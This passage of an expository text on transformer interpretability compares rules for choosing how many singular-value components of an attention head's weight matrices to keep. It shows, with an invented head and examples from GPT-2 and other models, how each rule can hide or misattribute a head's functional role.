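*From Weights to Concepts* makes such an inference when illustrating its results. It focuses on the five largest components of each CLIP head and describes them as defining the head's "primary functional roles". There is some evidence for this in CLIP, since the concepts assigned to these components agreed for many heads with labels from TextSpan, which uses the model's activations instead of its weights. In the invented head, however, a top-five rule would arbitrarily keep two of the sixty-one equal components.

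A count of three has a precedent in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which studied heads in the language model Chinchilla that pick out the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers decomposed the heads' queries and keys on real prompts and kept three components because the curve bent there for every head. These accounted for only about 65 to 80 per cent of the variance, so a 90 per cent cut-off would have kept more. Transplanting the low-rank attention from one run to another had the same effect as transplanting the full version, which justified keeping only three.

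One could also stop giving heads single labels. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, treat a head as a set of channels. Information passes between two tokens if they activate a matching pair of QK directions and a read direction of the OV matrix, all with non-negligible singular values. They use the singular vectors to place each head in a continuous space, where heads can be more or less alike. This would remove the need to choose between "one role" and "three directions" for the invented head. But the analyst would still have to decide whether an ordinary singular value of 1 is negligible next to one of 6.3.

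A head with no low-rank role can still have a role. Franco and Crovella give detecting identical tokens as an example of a role that isn't low-dimensional, and a count of 53 might be a fair description of a head that does this.

### If the role is in component 3

Suppose the invented head matches names with names, and component 3 does all of the matching. Component 1 directs attention to the first token of the text, and component 2 does something unrelated. Component 3 holds only 2.7 per cent of the energy.

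With the ratio rule, the analyst misses the role and names the head after component 1. The analyst also misses it with the energy-scaled noise edge, unless they remove component 1 and recalculate the edge. The rules that return three components keep the one that carries the role, along with two irrelevant ones. Three are few enough to test, but the rules don't identify which one matters.

The ratio rule's result also depends heavily on component 1. If component 1's squared value were 17 instead of 40, the largest ratio would be between components 3 and 4, and the rule would keep three components. The head would then have three candidate directions instead of one role, even though component 3 had not changed.

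An analyst who expects a component for the first token could set it aside before applying any rule. Dobriban and Owen describe a similar situation in factor analysis, where researchers often know the "giant" factors in advance, such as the tendency of many stocks to move together, and want to find the others. They also note that the best number of factors depends on whether the goal is to interpret them, remove noise from the data or make variables less correlated. For the invented head, setting component 1 aside makes the ratio rule select components 2 and 3. But this result depends on the flat bulk. If the largest noise value were about 2, the ratio after component 3 would be only 1.5, and the rule would select component 2 alone.

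Data about the inputs could put component 3 first. Sanyal and colleagues weight each singular value by how much real tokens vary along the component. With weights of 0.05 for component 1 and 2 for component 3, the scores would be:

```
component 1     6.32 × 0.05 = 0.32
component 3     1.73 × 2    = 3.46
```

By the usual standard for approximating a matrix, dropping component 1 would be a serious mistake. Sanyal and colleagues prove that the error, measured as the largest singular value of the difference, equals the largest singular value discarded. Keeping components 1 and 2 gives an error of 1.73, while keeping components 2 and 3 gives 6.32. They accept the larger error because a component along which tokens hardly vary has no effect on the softmax output. In a model with rotary position encoding, the discarded component could still have an effect, because its contribution would vary with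 the distance between tokens. That contribution would not depend on which tokens they were, so it would not affect a role like matching names.

### If the role is in the bulk

Now suppose that the head matches names through a direction in the bulk. This is plausible because, in the toy model of Franco and colleagues, features could line up with singular vectors all the way up to the head dimension, not only with the first few.

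Every rule that returns three components or fewer misses this role. The table also includes the effective ranks, for an analyst who ignores the warnings against rounding them and keeping that many components:

| Rule | Role in component 3 | Role in the bulk |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | Misses it | Misses it |
| Energy-scaled edge | Misses it | Misses it |
| Mean, known noise level, or edge after removal | Keeps it with 2 others | Misses it |
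| Stable rank, rounded to 3 | Keeps it with 2 others | Misses it |
| Participation ratio, rounded to 7 | Keeps it with 6 others | Keeps 4 of 61 |
| Entropy rank of 25 | Keeps it with 24 others | Keeps 22 of 61 |
| 90 per cent of the energy | Keeps it with 52 others | Keeps 50 of 61 |
| Entropy rank of 58 | Keeps it with 57 others | Keeps 55 of 61 |

The stable rank includes component 3 only because 2.75 rounds up to 3. If component 1 were 45 instead of 40, the stable rank would be 2.56 and still round up to 3. If component 1 were 50, the stable rank would be 2.4, which rounds down to 2, and the analyst would miss the role.

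The 90 per cent rule would probably keep the bulk role, but it wouldn't help an analyst name it. Because the sixty-one singular values are equal, the individual directions are arbitrary, and the closest would typically have a cosine of only about 0.32 with the direction that matches names. The fifty bulk components that the rule keeps would preserve, on average, 82 per cent of that direction's squared length. An analyst could therefore keep most of what the head needs for its role and still find no component with a recognisable list of names.

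In a more realistic bulk, each component would have a definite direction, but the spectral gaps would be too narrow for a label to be stable.

### Head 9.6 and two others

Head 9.6 of GPT-2 small resembles the second case more than the first. A rule that keeps one component would retain only the one that *Beyond Components* links to the first token, so the analyst would label this name mover a start-of-text head. A rule that keeps three would still leave out components 7 and 28, which respond to people. If the head's spectrum is like that of the median GPT-2 head, the 90 per cent rule would keep about 49 components, so the analyst would have to sort through the first-token component, components 7 and 28, and about 46 others.

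The same paper's results on comparing years show that the effect of a cut-off varies from head to head. In head 6.9, component 2 gives the relevant year token its highest score in every sentence, and its mask is 1.00. The three-component rules would keep component 2, but a one-component rule would discard it.

In head 9.1, five of the components that favour this token (numbers 3, 31, 32, 37 and 59) have a mask of 1.00. An analyst who kept only the three largest components would find one of the five and might correctly conclude that the head attends to the year, but would be wrong to conclude that a single component carries this role. A rule based on size would have to keep 59 of the 64 components to include all five. A cut-off can therefore lead to the right label for a head but the wrong account of how it performs the role.

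### Partial comparisons on trained networks

*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* contains the closest comparison on real heads. Angerami calculated the largest squared singular value, the participation ratio, the spectral entropy and the condition number for every QK matrix in GPT-2. The condition number is the largest squared singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one. The participation ratio and the spectral entropy were so strongly correlated that Angerami considers either one sufficient for most purposes in GPT-2.

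That correlation means the two measures put heads in a similar order, but they can still give very different numbers of components for the same head. The invented head has a participation ratio of 7.1 and an entropy rank of 25, so an analyst who treated both as counts would think there were about 7 directions to examine by the first measure and 25 by the second.

The condition number can differ from the other measures even more. It was modest in most GPT-2 heads but reached the millions in some larger models, and Angerami suggests that a few components in those heads may be almost inert. A single tiny value can produce such a large number. If one of the invented head's values of 1 became 0.00001, its condition number would rise from 40 to 4 million, while the participation ratio would barely change. Angerami doesn't assign roles to the heads, and says the spectrum alone can't show whether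 the most unusual heads track syntax, position or something else.

Even two estimates of the same noise edge can disagree. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) compared two ways of fitting the Marchenko–Pastur law to the weights of image classifiers. In one network trained on small colour photographs, the first method kept 138 of the 500 components in a fully connected layer and the second kept 117. In a convolutional layer, they kept 51 and 54 of the 250 components. Accuracy after truncating all the layers was 76.3 per cent with either method, so the choice made no difference for compression. But if each retained component received a label, 21 components in the fully connected layer would have a role under the first method and count as noise under the second.

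Nishikawa and colleagues also propose a score for judging a threshold. It estimates how closely each retained direction matches the true signal, then averages these estimates, giving more weight to components whose singular values are further above the threshold. The score's correlation with accuracy was about 0.85 to 0.93, but it would be less suitable for naming roles. With the same weighting and an edge of 2.04, component 1 of the invented head would have 79 per cent of the total weight and component 3, the name-matching component, only 5 per cent. The threshold could therefore score well even if component 3's direction was badly wrong, and the analyst would have no warning that its label was unreliable.

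Only Xu's comparison includes roles. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, Xu ranked whole heads by the effective rank of their outputs, summed over training, and classified the top 30 by what they attended to. Fourteen attended mainly to the current token, nine to the previous token and five to the token that induction requires, while two fitted no class. A high score was a good sign that a head had some recognisable attention pattern, but high-scoring heads had at least three different patterns.

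Removing the six highest-ranking heads cut the model's accuracy on repeated sequences from 16.1 to 0.85 per cent, while removing random heads from the same layers cut it to 10.6 per cent. This result alone does not distinguish the three induction heads in the group from the three previous-token heads. Removing any one of the induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while removing any one of the previous-token heads lowered it by no more than 1 point.

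Xu also tried other ways of summarising the same training histories. When Xu ranked heads by the sum over training, more than 90 per cent of the top 30 had a recognisable pattern, but only 53 per cent did when Xu ranked them by the fastest rate of change. The choice of summary therefore affected which heads an analyst would examine before assigning any roles.
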